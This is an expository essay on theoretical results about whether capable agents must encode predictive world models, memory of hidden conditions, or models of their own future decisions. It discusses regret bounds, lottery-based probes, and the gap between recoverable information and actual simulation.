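In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that when some states are hidden, an agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich set of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. Their method questions the agent repeatedly after the same history, which it recreates by resetting the environment. Also accepting histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs adds only a small error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

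### Average performance and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of a minimum success rate on every goal with a limit on average regret. This is much more realistic, since even the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiments failed completely at some goals.

When the true state is hidden, Nayebi uses bets on future observations. A test specifies a series of actions and asks whether the observations that follow will have some property. The agent bets yes or no, and the actions then run as specified. If the answer is yes with probability 80%, betting no wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, a relative shortfall of 75%. An agent with an average shortfall of 3% on bets like this can choose the wrong side at most 4% of the time. On bets that are close to even, the same average shortfall allows many more wrong choices, because each one reduces the chance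 of winning only slightly.

Simple bets do not reveal exact probabilities, since a perfect agent bets yes whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that two environments with hidden states can have the same best bet on every test and still differ in their probabilities. Offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with known odds gives more precise information. With ten lotteries, whose chances of winning range from 5% to 95%, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probabilities with a typical error of at most 5 percentage points.

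Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose a robot faces a door that always looks the same. On some days it has passed a sign that means the door will open with probability 80%, and on others a sign that means 20%. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, so it will be wrong on one kind of day. If the two kinds are equally common, its average shortfall is at least 37.5%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the signs.

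Likewise, if the best bet depends on a long-lasting hidden condition, a successful agent's memory must track that condition. Nayebi compares such internal variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that the agent would feel anything. Agents need only make the distinctions that their tasks test. If no bet depends on the colour of the sign, the robot can achieve low regret without remembering it.

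### Information without simulation

These theorems show that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to make its choices. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show whether an agent uses the model for planning.

The robot with the door could store the number 3 and flash green whenever k is 3 or more. It would answer every version of the ten-press question correctly without simulating any presses. A robot with a lookup table of the right answer for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, if it could store the table. An observer could still work out the probabilities from either robot's answers, but the observer, not the robot, would then be simulating the door.

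A lookup table is implausible for a very general agent because there are so many possible goals. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. This supports the argument from compression, but these theorems don't include a limit on the agent's size that would make the argument a proof.

### Why the recovered model is not a self-model

The model that Richens and colleagues recover makes action-conditioned predictions, meaning that it gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a particular action. For a robot at a door, the model might include the fact that pressing a button opens the door 30% of the time, but not the probability that the robot will press it. That probability depends on the robot's goal, which is set from outside the robot. In Meulemans and colleagues' notation, the theorem covers the environment model ρ(e | h, a) but not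 the self-model ρ(a | h).

None of these theorems shows that an agent applies its policy to situations it has only imagined, which it would have to do to simulate its own future. The agent does contain all the information needed for such a simulation. Its policy determines what it will do in every situation, and someone with a copy of the policy could recover the environment model from it, then use the two together to simulate the agent's whole future for any goal.

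The goals can mention the agent's own actions, but this doesn't require self-prediction either. Suppose the robot succeeds if it flashes green and then takes the ramp, or flashes red and then takes the stairs. It can flash either colour and then take the matching route, so its choice of colour shows only which plan it can carry out more reliably.

### When goals would test for a self-model

An agent would have to model part of itself if its goals depended on its own condition. For example, if the state includes the charge in the robot's battery, an observer can ask the robot to choose between using a full unit of charge on at most k of its next 50 trips and doing so on more than k. Richens and colleagues' theorem then implies that the robot's policy encodes how driving affects its battery. If the hidden condition in Nayebi's memory theorem is a worn motor, the robot's memory must track the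 wear whenever that wear changes which bet is best.

These are self-models in an ordinary sense, but they describe the agent's body and not its later decisions. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot that could break down permanently, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Testing for self-prediction requires goals that depend on later conduct the present agent doesn't control. Suppose engineers will replace the robot's software tomorrow, and they ask it to bet on whether the new version will take the ramp. One can treat the new version as a hidden part of the environment and apply Nayebi's theorem. If the new version is a finite process with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the bet, a robot with low regret must bet correctly in most cases where the new version's behaviour is fairly predictable. The same reasoning applies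 to a fault that will impair the robot's judgement.

This would show that those goals require self-prediction but not self-simulation, since a record of the new version's behaviour in trials could be enough to predict what it will do.

The theorems are harder to extend to a later self that runs the same policy as the present one. Changing how the agent bets might then change what it later does, so the environment would no longer have fixed probabilities for the agent to learn. Copies of the agent and predictors that respond to its policy cause the same problem. The grain-of-truth condition deals with this circularity for agents that already predict themselves, but it doesn't show that a successful agent must predict itself.

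Other work treats self-prediction as part of being an intelligent agent. Meulemans and colleagues build it into the definition of their embedded Bayesian agents. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a sufficiently general model of the world has to represent the system that contains the model, including that system's memory, actions and how its information may change, because the system is part of the world. This follows if the model has to cover everything nearby. But a system can perform well with a model that leaves out a great deal, so one would still have to prove that performing well requires the system to model its own future decisions.

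An agent may benefit from information about its own actions without representing them in a recognisable form. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) built small neural systems one component at a time. It found that a system could use its own action to make better predictions without storing that action in a form that a linear classifier could read.

No published theorem appears to prove that an agent must predict its own later choices, let alone simulate them, to perform well across a wide range of goals. Proving that prediction is necessary would require a natural set of goals on which every agent without self-prediction does badly. Proving that simulation is necessary would also require those goals to involve situations so new that the agent's past behaviour would not help predict its choices, and decisions that no calculation shorter than the agent's own could predict.
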